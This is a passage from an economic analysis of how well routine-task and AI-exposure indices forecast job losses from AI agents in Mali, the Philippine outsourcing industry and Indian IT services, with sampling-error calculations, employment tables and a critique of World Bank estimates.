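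*SE = √(D × p(1 − p) ÷ n)*

where *p* is the share, *n* is the number of workers in the sample, and *D* allows for the way the survey chose them. Gmyrek and colleagues had 12,644 observations for Mali. With a share of 1.35%, about 171 of them would be clerks. In a simple random sample *D* is 1, and the 95% range is 1.15% to 1.55%. But clerks tend to live near other clerks, and INSTAT took its households in clusters of 12. If clustering triples the variance, which is an assumption, the range widens to between 1.0% and 1.7%, or between 67,000 and 113,000 people.

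Even a correct forecast that a fifth of clerks will lose their jobs would then mean anywhere from 13,000 to 23,000 people, or 8,000 with the lowest census count. By the same formula, the 12% headline figure has a sampling error of only about one percentage point either way. The national total can therefore look quite precise even when the number of people most at risk is very uncertain.

### Errors that matter more for RTI or for AI scores

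| Problem | Effect on average RTI | Effect on AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No task data for farmers | Large, because most people farm | Small, because farm work has little exposure on any reading |
| Unanswered questions about reading | Large, because reading is part of the formula | None for fixed scores, but possibly large for task-adjusted ones |
| Coarse occupation codes | Moderate, because groups mix routine and varied jobs | Large, because whole occupations fall above or below a cut-off |
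| Few clerks in the sample | Very small | Large for the number of jobs at risk of automation |
| Old data | Answers describe offices before they had computers | Ratings describe AI systems that better ones have replaced |

The first and fourth rows differ because occupations are weighted by their share of workers. INSTAT's *Bulletin sur les indicateurs du marché du travail 2024* (2024) reports that 64% of Malian workers are in agriculture. If their RTI is wrong by half a standard deviation, the national average is wrong by 0.32 standard deviations. The same error for clerks, who are 1.35% of workers, shifts the average by less than 0.01. But clerks matter more than farmers in an estimate of how many jobs agents could take over, because nobody expects language models to do manual farm work. Doubling the number of clerks could come close to doubling that estimate.

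Broad occupation codes are less of a problem for a routine task intensity (RTI) index built from survey answers, because each worker's score comes from their own answers, not their job title. But when researchers apply these scores to a country that has only a table of employment by occupation, everyone in a broad occupation gets the same RTI again.

An old task survey may still describe a paper-based tax office well if the work there hasn't changed, but AI exposure ratings go out of date even then. *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (2026), a review by Hurulle and Ekanayake for the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, cites estimates that the exposure of a customer service representative's tasks rose from about 50% to 80% in the two years after late 2022. A ministry that wants current ratings needs to redo them every year or so, but could probably keep the same list of tasks for longer.

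### Ways to fill the gaps

The available remedies differ in cost and, more importantly, in what they can validate. The costs below are rough rankings.

| Remedy | Cost | What it can validate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by language models | Lowest | Whether a result depends on the choice of model | Models may share the same mistakes about local work |
| Job advertisements | Low | What formal employers now ask for | Very little coverage of informal or rural work |
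| Study of one industry | Moderate | Whether foreign task lists fit local jobs | Says little about other industries |
| Task questions in an existing survey | Moderate to high | How tasks vary among people with the same job title | Few respondents in rare occupations |
| National list of tasks | Highest | Which tasks belong to each local occupation | No information on how long workers spend on each task |

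Language models can produce task lists as well as rate them. Hurulle and Ekanayake think this could provide useful local detail, but it depends on what the model's training data contain about the country. If a ministry asks a model what a Malian clerk does and then how much of that work AI could do, the result uses no observations of Malian clerks. Using a second model would reveal some instability in the results, but agreement between the models would not show that either was right. In one comparison that Hurulle and Ekanayake describe, Claude placed interior designers among the 40 occupations with the largest rise in exposure, but ChatGPT did not.

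Job advertisements are up to date and come from employers, but they are biased towards formal, white-collar and digital work. They therefore cannot describe the average worker in Mali, where INSTAT counts 95.5% of employment as informal. The bias matters less if a ministry mainly wants to know what banks and telephone companies expect of new office staff.

A national task list takes a lot of work to build. The international classification describes 3,123 tasks, O*NET about 19,000 and the Polish classification nearly 30,000. The Polish list is the longest of these but not the most detailed for every job, since it groups orthopaedic surgeons with other surgeons, while O*NET describes them separately. The great advantage of a list is that researchers can rate it again whenever AI improves, without going back to the workers.

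Adding task questions to an existing survey would be cheaper than running a new one. Lewandowski and colleagues needed only 18 questions for their AI score, and most of those also measure routine work. But clerks make up only 1.35% of workers, so interviewers would have to reach nearly 30,000 workers in a national sample to find 400 clerks.

Hurulle and Ekanayake want statistics offices to collect task data regularly, and suggest studies of single industries as a practical start. In Mali, more than half of the clerks in the census table work in the capital, Bamako, so a study of offices there could cover much of the group at modest cost. Researchers could sit with payroll and accounts staff, record how long each task takes, and compare the results with the Polish and American lists. They should also note which records are on paper, since this determines what an agent could do in that office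 now. The comparison might show that foreign lists fit accountants well and secretaries badly, which would help the ministry decide what further research to fund.

Hurulle and Ekanayake point out that tasks are probably more similar across countries for software engineers than for farmers. This is somewhat reassuring for a forecast about agents, because the jobs for which task lists from other countries are least reliable are mostly ones that agents can't do.

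### Counting often enough to notice a loss

Measuring displacement requires counting the same occupations repeatedly with the same codes, which none of these remedies does. The interviews behind Mali's 12% ended in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, and INSTAT's October 2024 labour market bulletin still relied on 2021–22 figures. INSTAT also ran a dedicated survey of employment and the informal sector in 2017. These surveys provide a baseline from before generative AI, but no evidence about its effects.

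Mali also has a more frequent survey. INSTAT's *Santé, emploi, sécurité alimentaire et dépenses de consommation des ménages* (2019) covers only the third round of 2018, and a later INSTAT report uses the programme's 2024 employment data. Among other low-income countries, Rwanda is the strongest candidate because it moved to quarterly labour force surveys in 2019. Ethiopia and Zambia have dedicated labour force surveys from 2021 and 2022, but a single round can't show a trend. Zimbabwe and Bangladesh have quarterly surveys but are lower-middle-income countries.

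Frequent interviews help only if they include enough people in exposed occupations. With two surveys the size of Mali's and the same clustering as before, the share of clerks would have to fall by about a third to be distinguishable from chance, and by nearly half for the surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed up to June 2026, employment of young Americans in exposed occupations fell by 19% relative to other young workers. The surveys could easily miss a fall of that size among Malian clerks, and would almost certainly miss one confined to young clerks.

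Combining four independent rounds into one yearly figure halves the sampling error. INSTAT also returns to the same areas, and to the same households where it can find them, which makes changes easier to detect because differences between areas cancel out. Rwanda's sample of 19,030 is larger than Mali's, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Based on survey frequency alone, Mali and Rwanda could probably detect a collapse in clerical work, but neither could rely on its household survey to detect a moderate decline within a year or two.

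Payroll records might track this small group better than the household survey does. Government departments, banks and telephone companies employ many of the clerks whom agents could replace, and they know how many people they pay each month. A ministry that collected those numbers by job title would have no sampling error for the employers it covered, and it could see hiring stop before anyone lost a job. It would still need the household survey to find out what happened to people who were not hired, since fewer than a quarter of Malian workers are employees and most other work is in farming or trade.

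## Call centres in the Philippines and other outsourcing economies

Mali has too few exposed office workers to count reliably in its surveys. The Philippines, a lower-middle-income country throughout the decade to 2025, has between 850,000 and 1.9 million people who handle customer service or paperwork for foreign companies, depending on the source and year. Many of them work in call centres. RTI and the generative AI scores both give call-centre work high scores, so if either can forecast job losses from AI agents in a lower-income country, the losses should appear early in the Philippines.

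### The ILO's forecast of 2016

The International Labour Organization's *ASEAN in Transformation* (2016) estimated that 89% of salaried workers in Philippine outsourcing were at high risk of automation. Like the World Bank's forecast from the same year, the estimate used Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerisation, not RTI.

The 89% figure is surprisingly high given those probabilities. Frey and Osborne gave American telemarketers 0.99 but customer service representatives only 0.55, below their 0.7 cut-off for high risk. A Filipino who answers questions about phone bills would count as high-risk or not depending on which American job the forecaster matched them to. The ILO presumably matched most workers to jobs with higher probabilities than customer service. A different match could have moved several hundred thousand people below the cut-off.

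Outsourcing employment then grew 64%, from 1.15 million people in 2016 to 1.89 million in 2025, according to *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* (2026), published by the main industry association, IBPAP. The ILO had estimated exposure, not job losses, so this growth doesn't refute the 89%. But a careers adviser who took that figure as a forecast would have steered students away from an industry that went on to add about 740,000 jobs.

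### Why routine jobs can grow where companies send them

Routine tasks are easy to program and easy to script for workers in another country, which is probably one reason Goos and colleagues found that routine occupations in Europe tended to be easier to offshore. An American company that wants to spend less on customer service can replace the same worker with either software or a lower-paid person abroad.

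The number of jobs in the country that receives the work is roughly

*J = C × (1 − m) × s × h*

where *C* is the number of customer contacts, *m* is the share that software handles alone, *s* is the share of the remaining contacts that companies send to that country, and *h* is the amount of labour per contact. RTI is at best a guide to *m*. The table follows 100 million contacts from American customers, with *h* constant and invented values for *m* and *s*.

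| Stage | Software's share (*m*) | Share of the rest sent to the Philippines (*s*) | Handled in the Philippines | Handled in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0% | 20% | 20 million | 80 million |
| Early | 30% | 35% | 24.5 million | 45.5 million |
| Middle | 60% | 50% | 20 million | 20 million |
| Late | 80% | 60% | 12 million | 8 million |

In the early stage, American workers lose over 40% of their contacts while the number handled by Filipino workers rises by more than a fifth, although both do the same tasks. A forecast based on RTI would therefore predict the direction of change correctly in the United States but not in the Philippines. Later, both countries lose work. Offshoring can't offset automation indefinitely, because *s* cannot exceed 100%, and even then the Philippines would get only the contacts that software doesn't handle. Ten years of growth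 in the Philippines is therefore weak evidence about the next ten.

AI may also increase *s*. An early translation tool on eBay raised exports by 17.5%, and the economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI could similarly make it easier to trade labour across languages. The Philippines could then win customers who speak Japanese or Spanish, but countries with fewer English speakers could also compete more easily for the American customers on whom it depends.

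### Slower growth since 2023

The table shows the association's count beside the one from the government's business survey, where available.

| Year | Association's count | Change from previous year | Official count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.30 million | +5.7% | 764,053 |
| 2020 | 1.32 million | +1.5% | |
| 2021 | 1.45 million | +9.8% | 849,058 |
| 2022 | 1.57 million | +8.3% | About 855,000 |
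| 2023 | 1.70 million | +8.3% | |
| 2024 | 1.82 million | +7.1% | |
| 2025 | 1.89 million | +3.8% | |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1.94 million | +2.6% | |

The industry added about 130,000 jobs in 2023 but only 70,000 in 2025. The economist J.C. Punongbayan reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) that the contact-centre segment contributed to the growth, adding roughly 60,000 workers to reach 1.68 million. That segment also includes accounting, human resources and content moderation, so not all of these workers answer phones.

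Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is causing the growth. He argues that AI makes each customer contact cheaper, so companies buy more of them (Rogelberg, *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, August 2026). But the industry was growing long before ChatGPT, and its growth has slowed as the technology has improved. If AI were the main cause, one would expect growth to have sped up.

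Demand would also have to respond strongly to price. In a study that Punongbayan cites, AI assistance helped customer support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour, so the same number of problems would take 13% fewer hours. If firms passed the whole saving on to clients as lower prices, and demand responded as weakly as Goos and colleagues estimated for European industries, clients would buy about 6% more service and employment would fall by about 8%. A Filipino firm can do better by taking work from American call centres, but those call centres would then lose jobs.

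In July 2026, the association lowered its expectations for 2028 to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers (IBPAP, 2026). The original target, set in 2022, was 2.5 million, according to Human Resources Director's *AI was meant to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026). The low end would mean about 40,000 fewer workers than in 2025. Punongbayan points out that the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025, so part of the cut corrects an ambitious plan.

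The revenue targets provide a clue about what the association expects AI to do.

| Target for 2028 | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 million | $59.0 billion | $23,600 |
| New, best case | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |
| New, worst case | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |

The association cut its jobs and revenue targets by almost exactly the same proportion. If it expected Filipino firms to use AI to do the same business with fewer people, it would have cut the jobs target more. It seems instead to expect less business than before, either because rivals win it or because American clients install AI agents themselves and send fewer calls abroad. A score adjusted for technology use in the Philippines would not reflect agents installed in America.

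### Do the counts conflict?

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, gives a gloomier picture. Revelio is a US data firm that estimates employment largely from online professional profiles. It finds that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters. Before that, no quarter from 2009 onward had shown a year-on-year fall. The decline began in high-income countries.

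Call-centre employment can fall globally while growing in the Philippines. Suppose the world had 15 million call-centre workers at the peak, 1.5 million of them in the Philippines. If the Philippines then gained 10% while the world total fell by 5.3%, the other countries together would have lost about 7%. The early stage of the offshoring example would produce this pattern.

Revelio's result for middle-income countries is harder to reconcile with the association's count. Call-centre employment in those countries used to move in step with other office and administrative work, but since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or declined while the rest of white-collar work has kept growing. The Philippines could be an exception. The two sources also count different people, since Revelio looks for call-centre jobs while the association includes other employees of outsourcing firms, such as accountants.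 Profile data can also be misleading, because many workers don't have a profile and those who lose a job may take months to update theirs.

Accountants and others who don't deal with customers could explain some or all of the contact-centre segment's gain of 60,000 workers. Suppose that 1.2 million of the segment's 1.62 million workers in 2024 dealt with customers and 420,000 did other work. If the number dealing with customers didn't change, the number doing other work must have grown by 14%. If the number dealing with customers fell by 3%, the number doing other work must have grown by 23%. It is therefore quite possible that the number of Filipino call-centre workers didn't grow, but not that it fell by a large amount by 2025, unless the association's figures are badly wrong.

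Revelio's comparison also fits RTI poorly. American ratings score accounts clerks' work as much more routine than customer service clerks' work, so a forecaster using RTI would have expected call centres to fare better than other clerical work. Generative AI scores are high for both groups, so they don't predict the gap either. However, most of the growth in other white-collar work may have been in managerial and professional jobs, in which case RTI's forecast was less inaccurate.

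Official figures could in principle settle the question, but they are old. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *2019 Annual Survey of Philippine Business and Industry* and its 2021 successor give employment totals about 41% below the association's. *AI in the Philippine Information Technology and Business Process Management Sector* (U, Agner and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the two sources may sample different firms. Both totals grew by 11% to 12% between 2019 and 2021. In 2022, however, official employment rose by 0.7% and the number of businesses fell by 7.3% (The Manila Times, 2025), while the association recorded growth of over 8%.

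The official surveys also count customer relationship management, the largest call-centre category, separately. It had 462,961 workers in 2019 and, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority, 465,248 in 2021, while the industry as a whole gained 85,000. The 2019 figure is preliminary, but the comparison suggests that outsourcing jobs were growing mostly in other kinds of work even before ChatGPT. Newspapers did not report the 2022 results until January 2025, so a ministry that relied on this survey would have learned about the effects of AI agents years late.

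Unemployment figures are more up to date but far too broad. Slok also cites a fall in Philippine unemployment from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026 as evidence against displacement, but that comparison starts during the pandemic. *Philippines' unemployment rate falls to 5.3 pct in August* (Xinhua, 2026) gives 6% for July and 5.3% for August, compared with 3.9% in August 2025. *Philippines Unemployment Rate Rises to 5.4% as 900,000 More Filipinos Jobless* (Romero-Alcazar, 2026) reports nearly 900,000 more unemployed people in September than a year before.

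It would be equally wrong to blame AI for this rise in unemployment, which is almost half the size of the outsourcing workforce. If 5% of outsourcing workers lost their jobs and none found another, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. *PH needs better data to track workers behind AI boom, says economist* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports an economist's call for more detailed labour data to find out how AI is changing jobs.

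### What AI agents handle, and at what price

Companies have reported large amounts of automated customer service for almost three years. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, which it said was equal to the work of 700 full-time employees. That is nearly 3,300 conversations per employee a month, or about one every three minutes, which suggests that most were simple. In 2025, Klarna's chief executive conceded that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company resumed hiring people (*A Key Moment for a Growing Sector*, an article on the development site NextBillion, 2026).

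In September 2025, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce said it had cut 4,000 customer service roles, according to Rogelberg. In the Philippines, the association's 2024 survey found that two-thirds of its members were introducing AI. Only 8% had reduced their headcount because of it, while 13% had increased theirs, as U and colleagues report. The survey predates the spread of AI agents.

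Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, thinks AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. It also reports that TP, a larger rival, is aiming for annual savings of €150 million to €170 million from AI and other cost reductions. The same month, TP opened its 29th Philippine site, adding over 1,000 jobs (Macayan, 2026, *TP opens 29th Philippine site in Pasay, adding 1,000+ jobs*). A forecaster relying on company announcements could therefore cite TP as evidence for either job losses or job growth.

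Whether agents replace Filipino workers depends largely on price. Going by the association's figures, clients pay about $20,100 a year per worker in the contact-centre segment, or roughly $10 an hour for 2,000 hours. At that rate, a problem that takes 15 minutes costs $2.50 to resolve. The research firm Gartner predicts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, Human Resources Director reports. At $3, the Filipino worker would be cheaper for any problem that takes less than 18 minutes. An American call-centre worker earns around $17 an hour before overheads, so the software would be cheaper for any problem that takes her more than about ten and a half minutes.

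These figures help explain why AI could take jobs in the United States before the Philippines. They also show that low wages give Philippine jobs only narrow protection. If TaskUs is right about the savings, the $2.50 problem will cost between $1.25 and $1.88, and the advantage of low wages will be gone. Gartner and TaskUs can both be right only if they are describing different work, since agents might be cheap for lost passwords and expensive for disputed insurance claims.

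### American politics and other causes

North America accounts for 65% to 70% of the industry's buyers, so US policy could reduce the number of Filipino jobs regardless of AI. Punongbayan mentions the bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America Bill and proposals by the US Federal Communications Commission to bring call-centre work back to the country. He thinks that clients who expect restrictions might postpone expansion before any rule takes effect, and that economists should study this effect separately from automation.

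The two causes will be hard to separate, because restrictions on offshoring would change the price comparison. For the 15-minute problem, the Filipino worker costs $2.50, the software $3 and the American worker about $4.30. A company free to choose would use the Filipino worker, but if a law rules that out, the software is the cheapest option. A bill meant to bring jobs back to America could therefore lead companies to automate them instead. The Philippines would lose the work in either case, and its employment statistics would not show whether the work went to software or to American workers.

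Some of the slowdown has older causes. According to the newspaper Malaya, the association was already complaining of a shortage of skilled workers, rising costs and new rivals besides India before its planned review of the targets in 2025. When it cut the targets, it cited both AI and global competition (BusinessWorld, *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets*, 2026). Nobody has published an estimate of how much each contributed.

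### Missing vacancies

Call centres don't need to dismiss many people to shrink, because so many leave anyway. Suppose 30% of the 1.68 million workers in the contact-centre segment leave each year. Employers must then hire 504,000 people just to keep the total constant. If they want 5% fewer workers at the end of the year, they can hire 420,000 instead. No one loses a job, but one opening in six disappears. (The 30% is an assumption.)

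Forecasts of rising employment can hide a larger number of jobs that automation prevents. The research firm Cavell, cited by Human Resources Director, expects the number of human contact-centre workers worldwide to grow by 1.5 million, from 15.3 million in 2025 to 16.8 million in 2029. It also estimates that automation will prevent another 1.9 million jobs from being created, but a survey would record only the growth. Revelio's falling headcounts suggest that even the growth forecast may be too optimistic.

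Revelio finds that only 10.8% of call-centre workers who change jobs in the middle-income countries it studied move into technical support, customer success, software or data roles, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move into sales, clerical work or another customer service job, where they usually earn less. AI agents may also be able to do many of these jobs, so a ministry that counted every move as a successful transition would underestimate how exposed these workers still are.

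### African and Latin American call centres

African countries have much less of this work to lose, but several hope to attract more of it. *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector* describes African outsourcing markets as growing while AI changes the work on offer. It argues that software takes the predictable customer contacts and leaves people with the unusual or emotional ones. This would hurt new entrants, which probably need simple calls to train beginners and win their first clients. A Kenyan firm that never won a contract for simple calls would never create the jobs, as in the "white-collar bypass" that Gmyrek and colleagues describe.

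*Voices of change* (2026) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, managers, unions and business associations in Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Costa Rica, all upper-middle- or high-income countries. The study covers call centres, design, journalism and software. It finds limited adoption of generative AI and no clear evidence of mass job losses, but it also finds that tasks have changed and that each worker is expected to produce more.

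Interviews can't establish how many jobs have been lost, and a study of people still in an industry will tend to miss those who never got in. Interviews are better at uncovering changes that headcounts omit. If software answers the easy calls, a worker may spend the whole shift on angry customers and complicated complaints for the same pay. Her occupation's RTI would probably fall because her work has become less routine, and she would appear in the employment figures as unaffected by AI.

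## Software and office services in India and South Asia

Employment among software developers is a better test of the two kinds of index than employment in call centres. Developers score as safe on RTI but near the top on the generative AI scores. Call centre work scores as highly exposed on both, so job losses there would not show which kind of index is the better guide. The survey-based version of RTI counts programming as a sign of non-routine work, so a clerk who learns to code appears safer.

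India, a lower-middle-income country, had 5.4 million workers in information technology (IT) and outsourcing in 2023, according to the World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025). That is about 1% of the country's workers, but the industry produced 7.5% of GDP.

The Bank describes the work of application programmers as mostly routine, like that of secretaries and call-centre agents. This use of "routine" differs from the 2003 definition, because nobody can write down a procedure for finding the fault in an unfamiliar program. If "routine" now means whatever a language model can do, programming may qualify, but calling a job routine no longer helps predict whether AI can do it.

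### Exposed jobs and replaceable jobs

The Bank rated occupations on exposure to AI and on complementarity, the degree to which a job still needs a person when AI can do many of its tasks. It measured exposure with the text and image generation versions of the Felten index. For complementarity, it used an index that Pizzinelli and colleagues built in 2023 from O*NET's descriptions of working conditions. They sorted these conditions into six groups, including communication, responsibility and how routine the work is, so the newer measure still includes the older idea of routine work.

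Complementarity, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and the Bank uses it to mark down exposure:

*adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − θ)*

Suppose, using invented values, that a lawyer and a programmer both have an exposure of 6.5, but θ is 0.65 for the lawyer and 0.50 for the programmer. Adjusted exposure is then about 2.3 for the lawyer and 3.3 for the programmer. The adjustment moves judges and mathematicians out of the most exposed group of occupations and moves payroll clerks, call-centre agents and proofreaders into it.

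The Bank counts an occupation as exposed if its exposure is above the median for all occupations, and as replaceable if its complementarity is also below the median. In labour force surveys from five South Asian countries, 22% of jobs are exposed and 7% are replaceable, compared with 15% replaceable in other developing countries. The replaceable 7% provide about 14% of labour earnings, so they pay fairly well.

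A median cut-off classifies half of all occupations as exposed, regardless of how much AI can do. The 7% figure is therefore useful for comparing South Asia with other regions, but it is not an estimate of how many jobs AI could take over.

### Job advertisements before and after ChatGPT

To find out whether employers were already hiring differently, the Bank used 28 million online job advertisements that the research firm Lightcast collected between August 2020 and early 2025. The sample is far from representative of South Asian work. Managers and professionals account for 73% of the advertisements but only 8% of jobs, while farm workers account for 0.05% of the advertisements and 36% of jobs. Nearly all the advertisements are for jobs in cities, mostly in India. The sample would be unsuitable for a study of the whole workforce, but its biases matter less for a study of developers and office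 staff.

The Bank estimated

*log(listings) = β × after × exposure + occupation effect + month effect + ε*

where *after* is 1 from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 0 before it. The occupation effect removes lasting differences, such as there always being more advertisements for developers than for archivists. The month effect removes changes that affect all occupations equally. What remains, β, measures whether listings for more exposed occupations fell behind after the release. The table gives the main results, along with one for business services, where the Bank compared IT, software and back-office occupations with all others.

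| Comparison | Relative change in listings |
|---|---|
| Most exposed and most replaceable white-collar jobs, against other jobs | About −20% |
| Call-centre agents, against machine operators | −24% |
| Jobs needing only secondary education, more exposed against less exposed | −24% |
| Jobs needing a degree, more exposed against less exposed | No change |
| Entry-level jobs as exposed as a developer's, against those as exposed as an electrician's | −21% |
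| Senior jobs, more exposed against less exposed | No change |
| Business services, against other occupations | −35% |

All of these changes are relative. The Bank's chapter is ambiguous about this, but its press release, *Trade openness, technology adoption key to growth and jobs* (2025), specifies that the 20% fall is "relative to other occupations". Listings for the most exposed jobs without complementarity grew by 41% on average, while those for the least exposed jobs grew by 96%. If both groups had started with 100 listings, the most exposed group would have ended with 141, which is 28% fewer than the other group's 196. A school leaver might still have found more openings for call-centre agents than in earlier years.

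The evidence that complementarity protects workers is weaker than the Bank's summary implies. The Bank split occupations into four groups by complementarity and estimated β for each. From the least to the most complementary group, the estimates are −0.33, −0.39, −0.22 and −0.14. The last is not statistically different from zero, but the margins of error are so wide that it isn't clearly different from the first either. Lawyers and teachers may well be safer than programmers, but these data don't firmly establish that.

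Indian employers usually want a degree for software developer jobs, yet the Bank found no relative decline among jobs that require one. Much of the fall may therefore have come from data entry, customer service and similar work, which RTI also rates as exposed, rather than software development. The Bank does list software developers among the occupations behind the decline, but the 21% figure in the table comes from a line fitted across all occupations, so it does not measure the change in advertisements for developers. The Bank did not publish a breakdown by occupation and education together, which would settle the question.

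In the United States, too, Dominski and colleagues found that customer service contributed far more than software development to the decline among young workers. Models may be able to do much of a developer's work, as the generative AI scores indicate, but RTI may still have been a better guide to which exposed workers would lose openings first.

### Why 20% became 1.5%

A follow-up in the World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update* (April 2026) found much smaller effects. It compared firms instead of occupations, measuring each firm's exposure by the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT's release. Job advertisements by a firm at the 75th percentile of exposure fell by 1.5% relative to those by a firm at the 25th. The relative drop was 3.2% for South Asian affiliates of foreign multinationals and 1.1% for purely local firms.

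Both results can be right. If a company that used to advertise for ten programmers and ten client managers now advertises for eight programmers and twelve client managers, its advertisements for programmers have fallen by 20% but its total hasn't changed. The Bank found that exposed firms shifted their hiring towards less exposed and more complementary jobs. The 20% figure is more relevant to an IT student, and the 1.5% figure to a finance minister worried about total hiring.

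The Bank translates the 1.5% decline into 200,000 lost openings by March 2025, out of 13 million. It says it assumed that AI affected only the most exposed quarter of firms, which posted about 11% of the openings. But 1.5% of those firms' openings is about 21,000. To get 200,000, the Bank seems to have applied the decline to every firm.

The largest effect came from customers abroad. The Bank calculated how exposed the foreign buyers of 1,824 South Asian firms were to AI. Suppliers whose buyers were at the 75th percentile of exposure cut their job advertisements by 10% relative to those whose buyers were at the 25th, even after the Bank allowed for the suppliers' own exposure. The fall was 12% among suppliers whose jobs were less complementary to AI. These suppliers did not ask for more AI skills than others, which suggests that their customers were automating the work or buying less of it.

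As with the Philippine call centres, an index based on workers' tasks would not capture this risk. For example, one payroll company in Chennai might serve American banks and another Indian hospitals, with clerks at both doing the same tasks. The clerks would have the same RTI and AI exposure, but the first company could lose its contracts years before the second.

The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) is more hopeful. Since ChatGPT's release, South Asian suppliers have gained links with US customers faster when both are in sectors more exposed to AI. The Bank concludes that AI is creating new markets for the region. That could be true even if hiring has slowed, since a supplier with more customers may need fewer people for each. The number of links doesn't measure contract size or how many people work on each contract.

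### Headcounts at the large IT companies

Job advertisements measure attempts to hire, so they can fall whether employment is rising or falling. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, two of India's largest IT companies, publish their headcounts every quarter.

| Date | TCS | Infosys |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 488,649 | 259,619 |
| March 2022 | 592,195 | 314,015 |
| March 2023 | 614,795 | 343,234 |
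| March 2024 | 601,546 | 317,240 |
| March 2025 | 607,979 | 323,578 |
| December 2025 | 582,163 | 337,034 |

TCS and Infosys together added about 210,000 employees in the two years to March 2023 and shed about 39,000 the following year. In the last nine months of 2025, TCS's workforce shrank by 4.2% while Infosys's grew by 4.2%. The two companies sell similar services and employ similar people, so a forecast based on any occupational index would have been nearly the same for both.

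TCS announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its workforce, mostly in middle and senior grades. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. Companies have motives to overstate or understate the role of AI, so his denial isn't conclusive. But the cuts fell mostly on more senior staff, whereas the Bank found that senior openings held up and entry-level ones fell behind. Dismissals and weaker hiring may therefore be affecting different people.

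Staff turnover also affects the number of job advertisements. TCS reported that 21.5% of its IT staff left in the year to September 2022, at the height of the competition for developers, but only 12.5% in the year to March 2024. For a company with 600,000 employees, like TCS, that drop would mean 54,000 fewer people to replace each year, so it could advertise 54,000 fewer jobs without shrinking. AI might have contributed to the drop if it left people with fewer jobs to move to, but the end of a hiring boom might also have reduced turnover.

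### Other explanations for the slowdown

The hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 is the most serious alternative to AI as an explanation. Much of life had moved online, and companies around the world hired developers and support staff, then found that they had too many. The Bank's comparison begins in August 2020, so the boom takes up most of its "before" period. If exposed occupations boomed more than others, the correction would appear in the Bank's estimate as an effect of ChatGPT.

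The timing also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the decline. The Bank reports that listings for exposed occupations fell behind immediately after November 2022, but few Indian employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. A correction already under way explains an immediate fall more easily, although employers could have frozen hiring that quickly, perhaps anticipating AI's effects. In British data, Henseke and colleagues found that a similar decline disappeared once they allowed a separate trend for jobs suited to remote work. The Bank's published equation includes no such trend.

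Weak foreign demand fits the evidence less well, because India's exports of technology services continued to grow after ChatGPT's release while hiring in business services slowed. By March 2025, 12% of job advertisements in business services asked for AI skills, compared with 4% in other occupations. Ohnsorge (2026), the Bank's chief economist for South Asia, linked rapid AI adoption, a hiring slowdown and an export surge in the presentation *Jobs, AI, and Trade*. We would expect this combination if AI let each worker produce more.

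Exports per worker would also rise if companies that had over-hired put their spare staff, which Indian IT companies call the "bench", to work on projects. An outsourcer that has 1,000 developers but needs only 850 for its current projects could increase its exports by more than a sixth without hiring anyone or buying any AI.

Foreign buyers with high AI exposure are probably often technology and financial companies, many of which were cutting costs in 2023 for reasons other than AI. Those cuts could explain some of the 10% fall among their suppliers. The World Bank found no significant difference between suppliers in services and manufacturing, which is some evidence against this explanation, since a slump confined to IT budgets should have affected services suppliers more. However, a sample of 1,824 firms may be too small to detect such a difference.

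Foreign companies have also been moving work from Indian outsourcers to their own centres in India, known as captive centres or global capability centres. These centres employed about 1.9 million people in 2024, according to the industry association Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov. When a bank brings its software work in-house, TCS may lose a contract while a developer in Hyderabad only changes employer. The work still counts as an Indian export, so the shift could explain why the big outsourcers' headcounts stagnated while exports rose.

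Captive centres can't easily explain a fall in advertisements across a whole occupation, because they advertise for developers too. The Bank also found that exposed multinational affiliates cut their advertisements more than exposed local firms did. But its firm-level comparison includes only the 196,202 firms, out of 437,300, that had advertised before ChatGPT's release, so it leaves out any captive centre that opened in 2024 and everyone that centre hired.

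Later data could help separate these explanations. If the slowdown was mostly a correction, hiring for exposed jobs should recover once companies have absorbed their surplus staff. If AI caused it, the hiring gap between exposed and other jobs should widen as agents improve. The Bank's data on job advertisements end in early 2025, before agents were in wide use. In its October 2026 update, the Bank reports that 23.4% of formal Indian firms use some form of AI, compared with 42.7% in the United States, and that the difference is larger for sophisticated uses. Any effect of agents on Indian software jobs would therefore come mostly after the period covered by the advertisement data.

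### Three AI scores in India's labour force survey

The official labour force survey covers the farmers and labourers who are missing from online job advertisements. *The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) adds three AI exposure scores to the survey's 2025 round, which has about 449,000 employed people of working age in 130 occupation groups. Mishra converted the Felten index and Eloundou and colleagues' β scores from American job titles, but could apply the ILO–NASK index directly.

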